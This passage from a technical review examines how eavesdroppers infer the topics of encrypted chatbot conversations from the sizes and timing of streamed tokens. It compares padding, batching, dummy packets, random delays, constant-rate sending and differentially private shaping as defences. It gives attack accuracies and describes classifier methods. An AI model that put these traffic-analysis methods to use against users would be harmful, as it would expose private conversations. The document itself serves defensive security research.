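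Zhang and colleagues report the simulation's outcome in one sentence, without separate figures for padding, so the right-hand column comes from their earlier experiment, in which they withheld the lengths. Withholding the lengths is equivalent to padding the text perfectly. Random padding would still let an observer learn average lengths, and might protect the text somewhat less well.

The simulation may also be too pessimistic for DeepSeek's API. An observer there reads the counts from the number of 264-byte wrappers in each message, and a few dozen bytes of random filler would not disguise the difference between one wrapper and three. Padding every message to the size of the largest would disguise it, but would triple the size of the smallest. In DeepSeek's chatbot, the counts are visible in the bursts, so no amount of padding would hide them. Schneier reprints an abstract that also proposes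 padding for speculative decoding, where the choice between random and fixed-size filler matters for the same reason.

### Why the two studies disagree

An observer of padded traffic achieved an AUPRC of 92.9% in the Azure test, far above the chance level of perhaps 46%. In Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, a closely related model, an observer chose correctly among ten options 11% of the time, which is close to chance. The two percentages are on different scales, so they cannot be compared directly.

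Timing is probably the main reason. McDonald and Bar Or gave their classifier the arrival time of every message, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave theirs only the token counts. In the main Whisper Leak experiment, classifiers using only timing scored between 77% and 82% on Azure's gpt-4o-mini, and padding does not hide timing. The 11% therefore applies to an observer who ignores timing, and it does not show that padded GPT-4o traffic is safe.

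Timing may not explain the whole gap, since 92.9% is well above 82%. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different recordings, but it suggests that the padded sizes still contributed.

The tasks also differed. McDonald and Bar Or's classifier had to separate versions of one narrow question from questions on unrelated subjects such as rainbows, coding courses and Oracle installation errors. The versions must have produced similar answers, so even the length of an answer may have been a useful clue. Zhang and colleagues used medical prompts that all called for the same kind of diagnosis in the same format. With GPT-4o, their classifier presumably still had access to the number of messages in each answer, but it did no better than guessing, probably because the answers for different diseases were about equally long.

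Finally, McDonald and Bar Or had more data than Zhang and colleagues. Their main experiment included 10,000 recordings of the target topic, with about 8,000 available for training. Zhang and colleagues had around 5,000 traces of GPT-4o, or roughly 400 training examples per topic. A classifier needs many examples to find a faint pattern in noisy data, so more traces might have raised their result for GPT-4o a little, but could not have helped much if nearly every message contained two tokens.

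Neither study tried to recover the wording of a padded answer or tested the GPT-5 API with its current padding. In the stream from November 2025, OpenAI seems to have sent one token per message instead of two. This doesn't make the count trace more informative, because every message still carries the same number of tokens, but it gives the observer twice as many arrival times.

### The price, and what full padding leaves visible

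Weiss and colleagues warned in 2024 that padding would use more bandwidth. The extra cost per message turns out to be small:

- Cloudflare's seven sample lines have about 19 bytes of filler each, plus seven for the field itself. That is a little over a quarter of the roughly 95 bytes that a typical message had before.
- In the GPT-5 stream, OpenAI added about seven bytes of filler per message. The name of the field and its punctuation took up another 17, more than twice as much as the filler. Together they made each message about 9% larger.

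For an answer of 400 messages, either method adds around 10 kilobytes, far less than a typical photograph on a web page. OpenAI's percentage is lower because its messages were already about 265 bytes before padding, of which only four or five on average were text. Bandwidth is therefore a weak reason for a provider to leave padding out or for OpenAI's customers to switch it off. Padding every token to a larger fixed size, such as 32 characters, would add only about 28 bytes to the average message and would hide nearly every difference in token length.

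Even then, the observer could count the messages. The GPT-5 stream had 43 with text. At the 4.52 characters per token that McDonald and Bar Or use in their estimates, the answer would be about 194 characters long. The actual answer had 169. The estimate is a bit high because the answer was structured data full of short punctuation tokens, but it is accurate enough to tell a one-line reply from an essay. A provider could hide the count only by sending extra messages or holding back the answer.

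Padding also does not change arrival times, including the pause before the first word and the bursts that reveal DeepSeek's counts. It covers only responses. OpenAI's obfuscation field does not pad the request that carries the user's prompt, so an observer can still tell a short question from a pasted document.

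## Does sending several tokens at once protect better?

With padding, an observer still sees one message and one arrival time for every token. Batching removes most of these, but it leaves the length of the text visible, which good padding hides. Batching has made answers much harder to reconstruct. Its effect on topic classification has ranged from large to very small, for reasons that are only partly clear.

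### Sums instead of lengths

If a server sends a 400-token answer five tokens at a time, an observer records 80 messages instead of 400. The time between messages now covers five tokens, so a short pause before one of them is hard to pick out. The observer can still see the answer's total length and how long it takes to arrive.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of "Hello world", which has two tokens, of five and six characters (the second includes the space). Sending them together reveals only the sum, 11, which fits ten pairs of lengths, from 1 and 10 to 10 and 1. In general, there are C(n − 1, k − 1) ways to divide n characters among k tokens, because the k − 1 boundaries between tokens can fall in any of the n − 1 places between characters.

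The table shows how this grows with the size of the group, if tokens keep the same average length of 5.5 characters.

| Tokens per group | Characters per group | Possible divisions of one group | Possible divisions of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 10 billion |
| 4 | 22 | 1,330 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 55 | 5.3 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The last column is the fairer comparison because it covers the same amount of text each time. Going from single tokens to pairs multiplies the possibilities by ten billion, but going from groups of four to groups of ten multiplies them by only about 7,000. The real numbers are much lower because English rules out most of these combinations. Still, even small groups seem to remove much of the information an attacker needs to rebuild a text.

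Zhang and colleagues' attack, which uses a language model to write text that fits the observed traffic, shows why. If the attacker knows the length of every token, the attack can reject all tokens of the wrong length at each step, but if the attacker knows only the total length of a group, the attack can't enforce that total until the group's last token.

The 2024 attack also did worse against paired tokens, even though Weiss and colleagues trained a separate model on them. It achieved a perfect similarity score on 0.8% of opening segments from OpenAI's API, which sent GPT-4's tokens in pairs. The figure was 4.6% for ChatGPT in a browser and 13% for the custom chatbots in OpenAI's marketplace, which also used GPT-4 but usually sent tokens singly.

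A topic classifier doesn't need the individual lengths. It looks for patterns that recur in conversations on the same subject, and sums can form such patterns if the same words fall into the same groups. Consider two possible answers to a question about money laundering, assuming that each word is one token:

- "Yes, money laundering is illegal in most countries." has the lengths 3, 1, 6, 11, 3, 8, 3, 5, 10, 1. In groups of five, the sums are 24 and 27.
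- "Money laundering is illegal in most countries." has the lengths 5, 11, 3, 8, 3, 5, 10, 1. The sums are 30 and 16.

The two answers share seven consecutive lengths (11, 3, 8, 3, 5, 10, 1) but none of the sums, because the missing "Yes," shifts every later word to a different place in its group. Batching can therefore disrupt a pattern when answers differ by a word or two near the start. It helps much less if the model begins nearly every answer the same way.

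Sending tokens in groups of any size doesn't hide the total length of an answer, which also reveals information about the conversation. When Pouryousef and colleagues gave a classifier only two measures of a response's overall volume, it picked the right type of prompt from six options 37% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

### Batching in simulation

McDonald and Bar Or suspected that topics would leak even when tokens were sent in batches. They simulated batching on traffic they had recorded from several highly vulnerable services to find out how much it helps.

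Their program first merged messages that arrived at the same moment. It then combined every N messages into one by adding up their sizes and the gaps between them. With N = 5, for example, the messages of 95, 93, 93, 94 and 93 bytes in Cloudflare's recording would become one message of 468 bytes. The conversations stayed the same, so any change in the classifier's score had to come from the grouping.

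For most of the models tested, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk. The exception was gpt-4o-mini on OpenAI's API, where groups of five lowered the classifier's AUPRC only from 98.2% to 94.8%. If chance was about 46%, the classifier kept more than nine tenths of its advantage over guessing.

McDonald and Bar Or could not explain the exception. Timing cannot account for all of it, since classifiers that used only timing never scored above about 80% on gpt-4o-mini. Perhaps the model phrased its answers about money laundering so uniformly that the same words kept falling into the same groups. Comparing different models' answers would test this idea, but the researchers do not report doing so.

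The simulation may slightly understate how well batching works. A server that sends five tokens in one message needs only one wrapper, but the simulation adds up the sizes of five messages, each with its own wrapper. The extra wrappers make no difference when every group holds five tokens. But if the program had already merged some messages, or the last group was incomplete, they could reveal exactly how many tokens a group held.

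In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, sending tokens in pairs also made attacks on GPT-4o less accurate at identifying topics. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that larger groups weakened attacks on self-hosted systems but did not always stop them.

On gpt-4o-mini, padding lowered the AUPRC by about 4.5 points on Azure, slightly more than the drop of about 3.5 points from simulated batching on OpenAI's API. These results are a poor basis for ranking the two defences because the recordings came from different hosts. Batching also worked much better on most other models than on gpt-4o-mini, and nobody tested padding on those models.

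A provider can both pad its messages and send several tokens at once, but grouping tokens can make the padding less effective. The padding in the GPT-5 stream hid the length of texts up to 12 bytes, which is enough for nearly any single token. A pair of tokens averages about nine characters and will often be longer than 12, so an observer could tell long pairs from short ones. If OpenAI put several tokens in each padded event, it would have to round the length up to a larger multiple.

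### Batching at real services

Several services already grouped tokens when McDonald and Bar Or recorded their traffic, and the services' scores are not closely related to group size. The table gives the best AUPRC that any of the three classifiers achieved, first with all the data and then with only sizes or only times. An event is one update in the server's stream.

| Model | Tokens per event | Sizes and times, best result | Sizes only | Times only |
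|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% | 74.9% | 57.6% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 99.0% | 67.4% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 81.6% | 82.8% |

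Scores in the table don't consistently fall as the groups get larger. They do from Qwen down to Gemini, as one would expect if batching works, but these four models come from only three companies. Nova Pro sent about one token per event and was harder to attack than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent 55. Qwen sent 4.4, close to the five that removed most of the risk in the simulation, yet the classifier was almost perfect against it. Such a small difference in group size seems unlikely to explain this.

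Among Google's models, tripling the number of tokens sent at once made almost no difference, although Gemini 2.5 Pro might have scored a little higher if the researchers had collected as much data for it as for the other models.

The same model can also give different results on different servers. The best classifier scored 98.0% on gpt-4.1-mini at OpenAI and 89.7% at Azure, with about one token per event at both. This 8.3-point gap is more than twice the drop from simulated batching on gpt-4o-mini. Something other than the model and the group size must have caused the gap, perhaps the servers' speed or the way they pass text to the network.

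Comparing providers does not isolate the effect of group size, because Google, Amazon and Alibaba also differ in their models, hardware and software, and any of these could make traffic easier or harder to classify. The simulation changes only the grouping, so it is better evidence that batching reduces leakage. The recordings are more useful for showing that a particular service still leaks, and they show that a provider cannot assume that sending five tokens at a time makes it safe.

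The tokens-per-event figures are also rough. McDonald and Bar Or estimated them by assuming 4.52 characters per token, and rounded any result between 0.75 and 1.25 to one. More importantly, a server can put several events into one encrypted message. DeepSeek's API has about one token per event in McDonald and Bar Or's data, but Zhang and colleagues found up to three tokens in a message, each with its own wrapper. If Amazon's servers also combined events, Nova Pro may have sent more tokens at once than the table suggests.

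Qwen's average of 4.4 tokens per group also doesn't show how much the group sizes varied. If the sizes depended on the text, they would themselves have helped the classifier.

When a provider sends tokens in large groups, an attacker learns more from the timing of the groups than from their sizes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sends large groups, a classifier scored 83.4% using only the times, and adding the sizes raised that by less than a point. For Mistral, by contrast, a classifier got a perfect score using only the sizes and did far worse using only the times.

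### The delay for users

Batching makes users wait for text. If a model produces a token every g milliseconds and the server sends N tokens at a time, new text appears every N × g milliseconds. The first token in each group waits (N − 1) × g milliseconds for the others. The last token does not wait, so the answer finishes at the same time as it would without batching.

Pouryousef and colleagues measured median gaps between packets of about 19 to 52 milliseconds for ten open models, depending on the model. Commercial models may be faster or slower, but these figures give an idea of the delays:

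| Tokens per group | Time between updates at 19 ms per token | Time between updates at 52 ms per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 0.05 s |
| 5 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 55 | 1.0 s | 2.9 s |
| 400 (the whole answer) | 7.6 s | 20.8 s |

Sending tokens in groups of five seems to cause little delay. Even with the slowest of these models, about four words would appear at a time, nearly four times a second, which is faster than most people read. Groups of 55 would make the same model pause for almost three seconds between updates. For a given group size, the delay shrinks as models get faster. A model that produced a token every five milliseconds could send 50 at a time and still update the screen four times a second.

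Zhang and colleagues write that too many tokens per message "significantly degrade user experience", and consider this the main limit on batching. Their evidence is thin, consisting of two online discussions from 2024, one of them a complaint that GPT-4o on Azure "sends chunks at once in a short time" instead of flowing continuously. Neither is a study of how many tokens a message can contain before users mind.

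An app can also avoid some of the unevenness by displaying each group's tokens one by one while the next group is on its way. The user then sees a steady flow, but an observer still sees only groups. The text finishes appearing about one group later, which is up to 0.3 seconds with groups of five.

The wait for the first words is harder to hide from users. A provider could make answers seem to start at once by sending the first few tokens singly and later ones in larger groups, but this would expose the part of the answer that Weiss and colleagues found easiest to reconstruct. At busy times of day in early 2024, ChatGPT instead sent the first two tokens together in 80% of answers and rarely grouped later ones.

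### Group sizes in 2026

Nobody seems to have published group sizes for the commercial APIs of 2026. McDonald and Bar Or made their recordings before providers introduced their fixes in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues' figures are also from 2025. Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark is from September 2026, but it covers open models on the team's own server, which sent each piece of text as soon as the model produced it.

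The most recent evidence about a large vendor is the GPT-5 stream from November 2025. It had one token per event, but a list of events doesn't show whether two of them were sent in the same message. Studies of the newer models should record the encrypted traffic as well as the events, because counting tokens per event seems to have missed the groups of tokens that DeepSeek sent together.

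## Can timing be hidden too, and at what cost?

A service could hide nearly all of its timing by sending messages of one size at fixed intervals. This would probably add little overhead for chatbot answers, but no provider has announced such a defence. Lighter measures, mainly dummy packets, have worked less well in tests.

### Why padding leaves timing alone

Padding adds bytes to a message the server was already going to send, without changing when it leaves. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), which sorts defences by what they alter, defines size padding as a change that does not affect timing or direction.

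Arrival times depend partly on what the model is writing. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's answers to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to check for prime numbers. The June 2023 model was equally fast on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast. OpenAI had apparently introduced methods that use less computing time on predictable text, as speculative decoding does.

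A model takes roughly the same time to generate each token, so an observer who can't see individual messages can still estimate an answer's length from the total time. The server's load and the way it passes text to the network also affect the gaps between messages.

### Attacks that use timing

Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about their attack in January 2024, shortly before Weiss and colleagues began notifying vendors of theirs. In the simplest version of Carlini and Nasr's attack, the observer knows that a user has asked for either the first 50 numbers or 50 random ones. A classifier trained on 250 recordings of each request was right 94.7% of the time about which one GPT-3.5 was answering.

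The same attack was right only 60% of the time on Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each token had its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so Carlini and Nasr could work out the number of tokens from the packet's size and correct the timings, which raised accuracy to 100%. Enough padding would have hidden the token counts needed for this correction, though it would not have changed the arrival times.

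An observer rarely knows that a user has sent one of two exact prompts. In a more realistic test on ChatGPT's website, Carlini and Nasr distinguished medical from programming questions 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. They also identified a story's language from ten options just under half the time. These results overstate what timing alone reveals, because the classifier also used packet sizes.

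Such attacks can also go out of date quickly. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed its servers. Accuracy declined gradually on GPT-4 and held steady on Claude for the whole month.

*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) describes attacks that use only the total time and the total sizes of the request and answer. One identifies the language into which a user is translating. Models split some languages into more tokens than others, so the attacker estimates the number of tokens from the time and compares it with the size of the answer. Average precision was between 76% and 83% for three translation models on remote servers. Another attack infers which category a model chose when asked to classify a text and explain its choice, because the model tends to write longer explanations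 for some categories than for others. Over the internet, this attack correctly inferred GPT-4o's choice 74.7% of the time.

The Whisper Leak experiment is the broadest test of timing alone. McDonald and Bar Or trained three types of classifier on arrival times from 28 models, and each type averaged an AUPRC of about 70%. Chance was about 46%, and the weakest classifiers scored between 46% and 47%. The best scores were above 80% for all three Gemini models and for three of OpenAI's models on Azure, where GPT-4.1 nano had the highest at 85.4%. The same model reached 77.8% on OpenAI's own servers.

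These scores also roughly show how much perfect size padding could achieve. For GPT-4.1 nano on Azure, the best classifier scored 91.0% with sizes available, so hiding every size would lower the score by less than six points. For Mistral Large, the score would fall from 100% to about 64%. Padding therefore helps most on services whose timing reveals little.

Pouryousef and colleagues found that timing was the most useful single group of features for identifying which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent. A classifier using timing alone was 55.4% accurate, compared with 17% for random guessing. Yet removing timing from a classifier that had every other feature lowered accuracy by only 7.3 points. Much of what timing reveals is also visible in sizes and volumes, so a defence has to address all of them.

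### Dummy packets

Dummy packets are fake messages that the server mixes into the stream and the user's software discards. McDonald and Bar Or prefer them to constant-rate sending because real tokens still go out as soon as they are ready.

A program simulated the defence on recorded traffic. It merged messages that arrived within five milliseconds of each other, then inserted fake messages at random intervals averaging half the usual gap between messages, or about two fakes for every real message. It drew the size of each fake from a distribution based on the service's real messages. The table gives the AUPRC before and after the defence was applied, for classifiers that used only times or only sizes.

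| Model and host | Times only | Sizes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, Azure | 83.6% → 75.9% | 86.6% → 83.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 82.2% → 81.7% | 81.0% → 81.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 81.1% → 77.2% | 80.5% → 79.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI | 79.6% → 75.9% | 98.2% → 93.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI | 77.1% → 72.0% | 95.1% → 84.3% |
| Grok 3 mini, xAI | 70.4% → 66.7% | 90.0% → 72.1% |
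| Mistral Large, Mistral | 64.4% → 64.6% | 95.3% → 88.6% |
| DeepSeek R1, Azure | 63.7% → 60.9% | 87.8% → 70.8% |

The fake messages did more to hide sizes than times. Size-based scores fell by 17 or 18 points for Grok and DeepSeek but hardly changed for Claude and Gemini. The largest drop in a timing score was 7.7 points, and the timing scores for Gemini and Mistral barely fell. This may be partly because fake messages placed between real ones don't change when an answer starts or ends.

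According to McDonald and Bar Or, hiding timing takes two to three times the normal traffic. A 400-message answer in GPT-5's stream format would grow from about 115 kilobytes to as much as 350. Padding adds about 10 kilobytes to the same answer.

In *NETECHO*, Zhang and colleagues simulated dummy packets by copying existing packets to random places in the sequence. They then measured how often a classifier picked the right topic out of ten. The second column gives the results from their main experiment, which had no dummy packets.

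| System and subject | No dummies | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek API, medical | 94% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 23% | 15% |
| DeepSeek API, legal | 89% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 24% | 12% |
| GPT-4o chatbot, medical | 92% | 91% | 94% | 96% | 83% | 33% |
| GPT-4o chatbot, legal | 89% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 90% | 39% |
| vLLM chatbot, medical | 92% | 69% | 94% | 30% | 24% | 32% |
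| vLLM chatbot, legal | 90% | 87% | 91% | 77% | 17% | 13% |

In most rows, the attack's accuracy holds up until dummies equal 20% of the original traffic. It collapses by 50% for DeepSeek and vLLM, but only between 50% and 100% for the GPT-4o chatbot. The rows for DeepSeek's API are probably mislabelled. They appear to show the attack becoming more accurate when a few dummies are added, but their figures fit DeepSeek's chatbot, where accuracy without dummies was 98% and 93%. The vLLM medical row is also erratic, because it shows 1% of dummies protecting users better than 5%, which is implausible.

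Zhang and colleagues write that adding up to 20% dummies lowered accuracy by only 2% on average. That figure seems to average the results for every rate from 1% to 20%. At 20% alone, mean accuracy is about ten points below the main results, almost entirely because of the vLLM medical row.

The collapse at higher rates looks far more encouraging than McDonald and Bar Or's results, where two fakes per real message left most of the leak in place. The tasks differ, as they did in the padding tests, and the training may differ too. A classifier trained only on clean traffic could fail abruptly when many dummies are added, whereas an attacker who knows about the defence would train on traffic that contains them. Until someone repeats the test with such an attacker, it is safer to rely on McDonald and Bar Or's results.

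Research on website traffic supports this caution. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) cites accuracies of over 90% for recent attacks on FRONT and WTF-PAD, two lightweight defences for the Tor anonymity network that rely on dummy packets. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) reports that deep-learning attacks can still find usable patterns in traffic defended this way.

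### Random delays

A server can also delay each message by a random amount. This obscures the individual gaps between messages but does little to hide the model's average speed.

Suppose a model produces a token every 20 milliseconds on easy text and every 22 on hard text, and the server adds a random delay of between 0 and 50 milliseconds to every gap. The added delay has a standard deviation of about 14 milliseconds, seven times the difference, so an observer can learn almost nothing from a single gap. Over 400 gaps, the noise in the average shrinks to 14/√400, or about 0.7 milliseconds, and the two-millisecond difference becomes easy to see. The delays also add about ten seconds to the time the answer takes.

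The server could avoid this slowdown by counting each delay from the moment the token was ready. Delays then wouldn't add up, and the answer would finish at most 50 milliseconds late. But the observer would know the answer's total duration to within 50 milliseconds, and so the average gap between tokens to within about an eighth of a millisecond. The version that adds less delay hides the average even less.

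An observer who sees several conversations on the same subject can average over those as well. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured how much random delay is needed against a related attack, in which another customer tries to learn from response times whether a text is in a shared cache. The delay had to average 9 to 16 times the time difference it was hiding, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, to cut the attacker's advantage to 0.1, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means always right.

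Delaying only the first token doesn't solve the problem either, because the model keeps producing tokens in the meantime and the backlog can reveal the delay. *Mirage* (2026), a defence against cache-timing attacks, therefore delays every token by the same amount. This protects against cache-timing attacks, which rely on the initial pause, but it leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged for an observer trying to infer the topic.

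Delays and dummies may work better together. *Tracing the Chain* (2026) examines methods of matching the traffic that enters and leaves a computer a hacker uses as a relay. Tripling the number of packets with dummies made these methods only modestly less successful, while doubling the number and adding random delays almost completely defeated one of them. Even the light version of these delays held a quarter of packets for up to a second. In a chatbot, a delayed word holds up every word after it, so users would notice.

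Ordinary network noise gives little protection. When Zhang and colleagues randomly removed or swapped up to 10% of packets, the attack's accuracy at identifying topics mostly stayed above 80%. At least part of that test is unreliable, because the vLLM results for medical and legal topics are identical to the last digit.

### Stronger options

Several other measures go further. Some of them hide different things and could work in combination.

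| Measure | What it hides | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate sending with fixed sizes | Token lengths, counts and gaps | When the answer starts and ends | Short delays and some dummy messages |
| Rounding the total length | Most of the answer's exact length | The rounded length, and gaps between messages | Dummy messages after the answer |
| Switching streaming off | Individual sizes and gaps | Total size and total time | A wait for the whole answer |
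| Differentially private shaping | Differences in traffic up to a chosen size | Larger differences, partly | Dummy data, delays and equipment at both ends |
| VPN | The service's address, from local observers | The pattern of sizes and times | Trust in the VPN company |

### Constant-rate sending

Carlini and Nasr propose that the server send one message at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it sends one and holds the rest. If all the messages are the same size, an observer learns only when the answer starts and ends.

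Carlini and Nasr used the timing of GPT-4o's answers to estimate how much delay and bandwidth would be added by sending messages at fixed intervals. A message every 10 milliseconds would cause almost no delay but use 50% to 300% more bandwidth. With a message every 80 milliseconds, at least nine in ten would carry real text, so bandwidth would rise by less than 10%, and tokens would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later. Carlini and Nasr expect the defence to stop their attacks "completely". This follows from the design, although they calculated only the added delay and bandwidth and did not attack it.

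Many models generate text faster than one token every 80 milliseconds, so sending tokens at that rate would delay their answers. The fastest of the ten open models that Pouryousef and colleagues measured produced a token about every 19 milliseconds, so a 400-token answer would take 32 seconds to arrive instead of eight. The server could avoid this delay by putting several tokens in each message and padding the message to a fixed size.

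Ten messages a second, each with room for 48 characters, could carry twice as much text as this model produces. In the GPT-5 stream's format, which has 260 bytes of unchanging content per message, this would take about 3 kilobytes a second. Sending each token separately without padding takes about 14 kilobytes a second, because the server repeats those 260 bytes with every token. Constant-rate sending could therefore use less bandwidth than ordinary streaming, and would usually delay text by at most about a tenth of a second. These are only estimates, and a real system would also have to start sending when the request arrives, to hide the pause before the first word, and keep the rate steady when the server is busy.

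The idea has a reputation for high overhead because researchers developed it mainly for websites. BuFLO, from 2012, sends packets of equal length at a fixed rate for at least a set time. CS-BuFLO adapts the rate to network congestion, and Tamaraw uses separate rates for the two directions and rounds up the total amount of data. Liu and colleagues cite bandwidth overheads of more than 100% for BuFLO and CS-BuFLO, and 135% for Tamaraw, along with a 78% increase in delay for Tamaraw.

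A web page arrives in bursts, so any fixed rate is either too slow during the bursts or wasteful between them. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason constant-rate shaping is secure but inefficient. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes schemes with lower overhead for household devices, which also send little data most of the time. Carlini and Nasr point out that a chatbot's answer is much steadier than either kind of traffic.

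### Hiding the length of an answer

Constant-rate sending still reveals how long an answer takes. The server can obscure this by sending dummy messages after the answer ends until the total number of messages reaches a multiple of a fixed number, as Tamaraw does for web pages.

If answers have up to 2,000 tokens, using dummy messages to round each length up to the next hundred reduces 2,000 possible lengths to 20. This adds 50 tokens' worth of messages on average, or about 12% for a 400-token answer. Rounding up to 64, 128, 256 and so on leaves only six possible lengths, but adds about a third on average. The user doesn't have to wait, because the dummies come after the text. However, if the user asks the next question before the dummies finish, the server must keep sending them or the observer may learn when the real answer ended.

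A service that switches streaming off sends the whole answer at once, so an observer can't see the gaps between its pieces or the size of each one. The total response time still leaks, and Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie designed their attack for this case. Turning streaming off made the attack less accurate but did not stop it. They inferred GPT-4o's choice of category 86.9% of the time with exact token counts, which streaming can reveal, and 74.7% of the time with only the response time.

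The server could pad the complete answer and release it only at set times, such as every ten seconds. An observer would then learn little beyond how many ten-second periods passed before the answer arrived. But users of the ten open models would already wait 8 to 21 seconds for a complete 400-token answer, and the schedule would add up to ten more. This delay may be acceptable for overnight document processing, but few people would want it in a chatbot.

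### Differentially private shaping

NetShaper is designed to provide most of the protection of constant-rate sending without fixing the rate. It queues outgoing data and, at regular intervals, adds a random number to the queue's length and sends that many bytes. It makes up any shortfall with dummy data and leaves any excess in the queue for later.

The random number provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about its input. Let d and d′ be two streams of traffic that differ by no more than a chosen amount, and let M be the shaping. For every set R of possible results,

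P[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ

When ε and δ are small, both streams produce almost the same range of results, so an observer cannot easily tell them apart. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where Δ is the largest difference in bytes that the guarantee covers.

NetShaper's guarantee applies to a single interval. Over a whole stream it weakens, because the privacy loss grows roughly as the square root of the stream's length. It is also weaker for streams that differ by more than Δ. NetShaper is not designed to hide which application someone is using.

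Sabzi and colleagues tested it on video streaming and a web service. Without any defence, their classifier could tell which of 100 videos someone was watching with over 99% accuracy. They report that noise too small to give a strong formal guarantee still defeated the best attacks, though a better classifier might succeed against the same noise.

NetShaper looks inefficient for a single chatbot conversation. If Δ is 1,000 bytes (about four streamed messages), with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for each interval, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4,800 bytes. Its positive half adds an average of 1,900 bytes of dummy data per interval. At ten intervals a second, that is 19 kilobytes a second, compared with about 3 for the constant-rate design.

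NetShaper becomes more attractive when many people share it, because the amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of connections. A hospital, for example, could send all its staff's chatbot traffic through one tunnel. But the hospital would need the LLM provider's help, because the other end of the tunnel would have to be inside the provider's network. Otherwise an observer could record the traffic after it left the tunnel.

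### VPNs and relays

A VPN sends all of a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the VPN company's server, so a stranger on the same Wi-Fi cannot see which service the user is contacting. The tunnel also mixes the conversation with the user's other traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can separate one conversation from the next, which is harder in a busy tunnel.

Sabzi and colleagues stress that a VPN's extra encryption does not change the pattern of sizes and times. If the user is running only the chatbot, the tunnel carries much the same pattern as before. The VPN company and anyone between its server and the LLM provider can still record the traffic.

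Tor goes a little further by sending data in 512-byte cells. A streamed message of 290 bytes would fit into one cell, which should mostly hide token lengths but would not hide arrival times. Fixed-size cells have not been enough to hide which website someone visits. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 100 sites in which Tor traffic leaked about 6.6 of the 6.64 bits needed to identify the site every time.

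A relay could better protect its connection to the user by collecting the provider's messages and passing them on in fixed sizes at a constant rate, instead of just forwarding them. Software on the user's device can't do this alone, because the messages have already crossed the network by the time it receives them.

### Is some leakage inevitable?

Liu and colleagues argue that zero leakage is unattainable in any system that puts efficiency first. Their theorem concerns two things a user might be doing, such as visiting one website or another, and rests on five premises:

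- Some feature of the traffic, such as the total bytes in ten seconds, differs between the two activities by at least Δ on average before encryption.
- Encryption, defences and the network together change the traffic by no more than C on average, on a scale that combines size, timing and direction.
- The feature changes by at most L for every unit of change in the traffic.
- The observer's measurements preserve at least a share ρ of the difference.
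- C is smaller than Δ/(2L).

The proof follows the difference from the server to the observer. Changes on the way can shift each activity's average by at most LC, so at least Δ − 2LC of the difference survives, and the observer can measure a share ρ of that. If both activities are equally likely, the information leaked in bits is at least

(1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)²

and the best possible guess is right with a probability of at least ½ + ρ(Δ − 2LC)/4. In the paper's example, ρ is 0.8, Δ is 1 and LC is 0.2. The observer then guesses correctly at least 62% of the time, although the guaranteed leak is only 0.04 bits out of a possible one.

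Even such a small leak adds up over repeated observations. If a user did the same thing in 100 independent sessions, the paper's bounds imply that the observer's error rate would fall from 38% to below 3%.

The theorem is correct, but it depends mostly on its fifth premise, that the defence changes the traffic too little to erase the difference. If LC rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example, the guaranteed leak falls to zero and the theorem no longer applies. Liu and colleagues justify their premises by noting that real systems tolerate only limited delay and overhead. But a limited C can still be larger than Δ/(2L), particularly when the two activities produce similar traffic without a defence.

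They also argue that making all traffic alike would destroy the applications, because video and voice calls need very different amounts of data. This is convincing when an observer wants to know which application someone is using, but much less so when the observer is trying to tell apart two answers from the same chatbot, which the service could easily send in the same way.

A chatbot could answer every question with 600 messages of 308 bytes, sent at ten a second for one minute, with dummy messages once the text ran out. If no answer took longer than a minute, the traffic would be identical for every answer and would reveal nothing about the content. Each answer would take up about 185 kilobytes, compared with about 115 for a padded 400-token answer in the GPT-5 format. The overhead would be proportionally much larger for one-line replies. The service would also have to hide the size of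 the prompt and the timing of follow-up questions, but all of this is possible.

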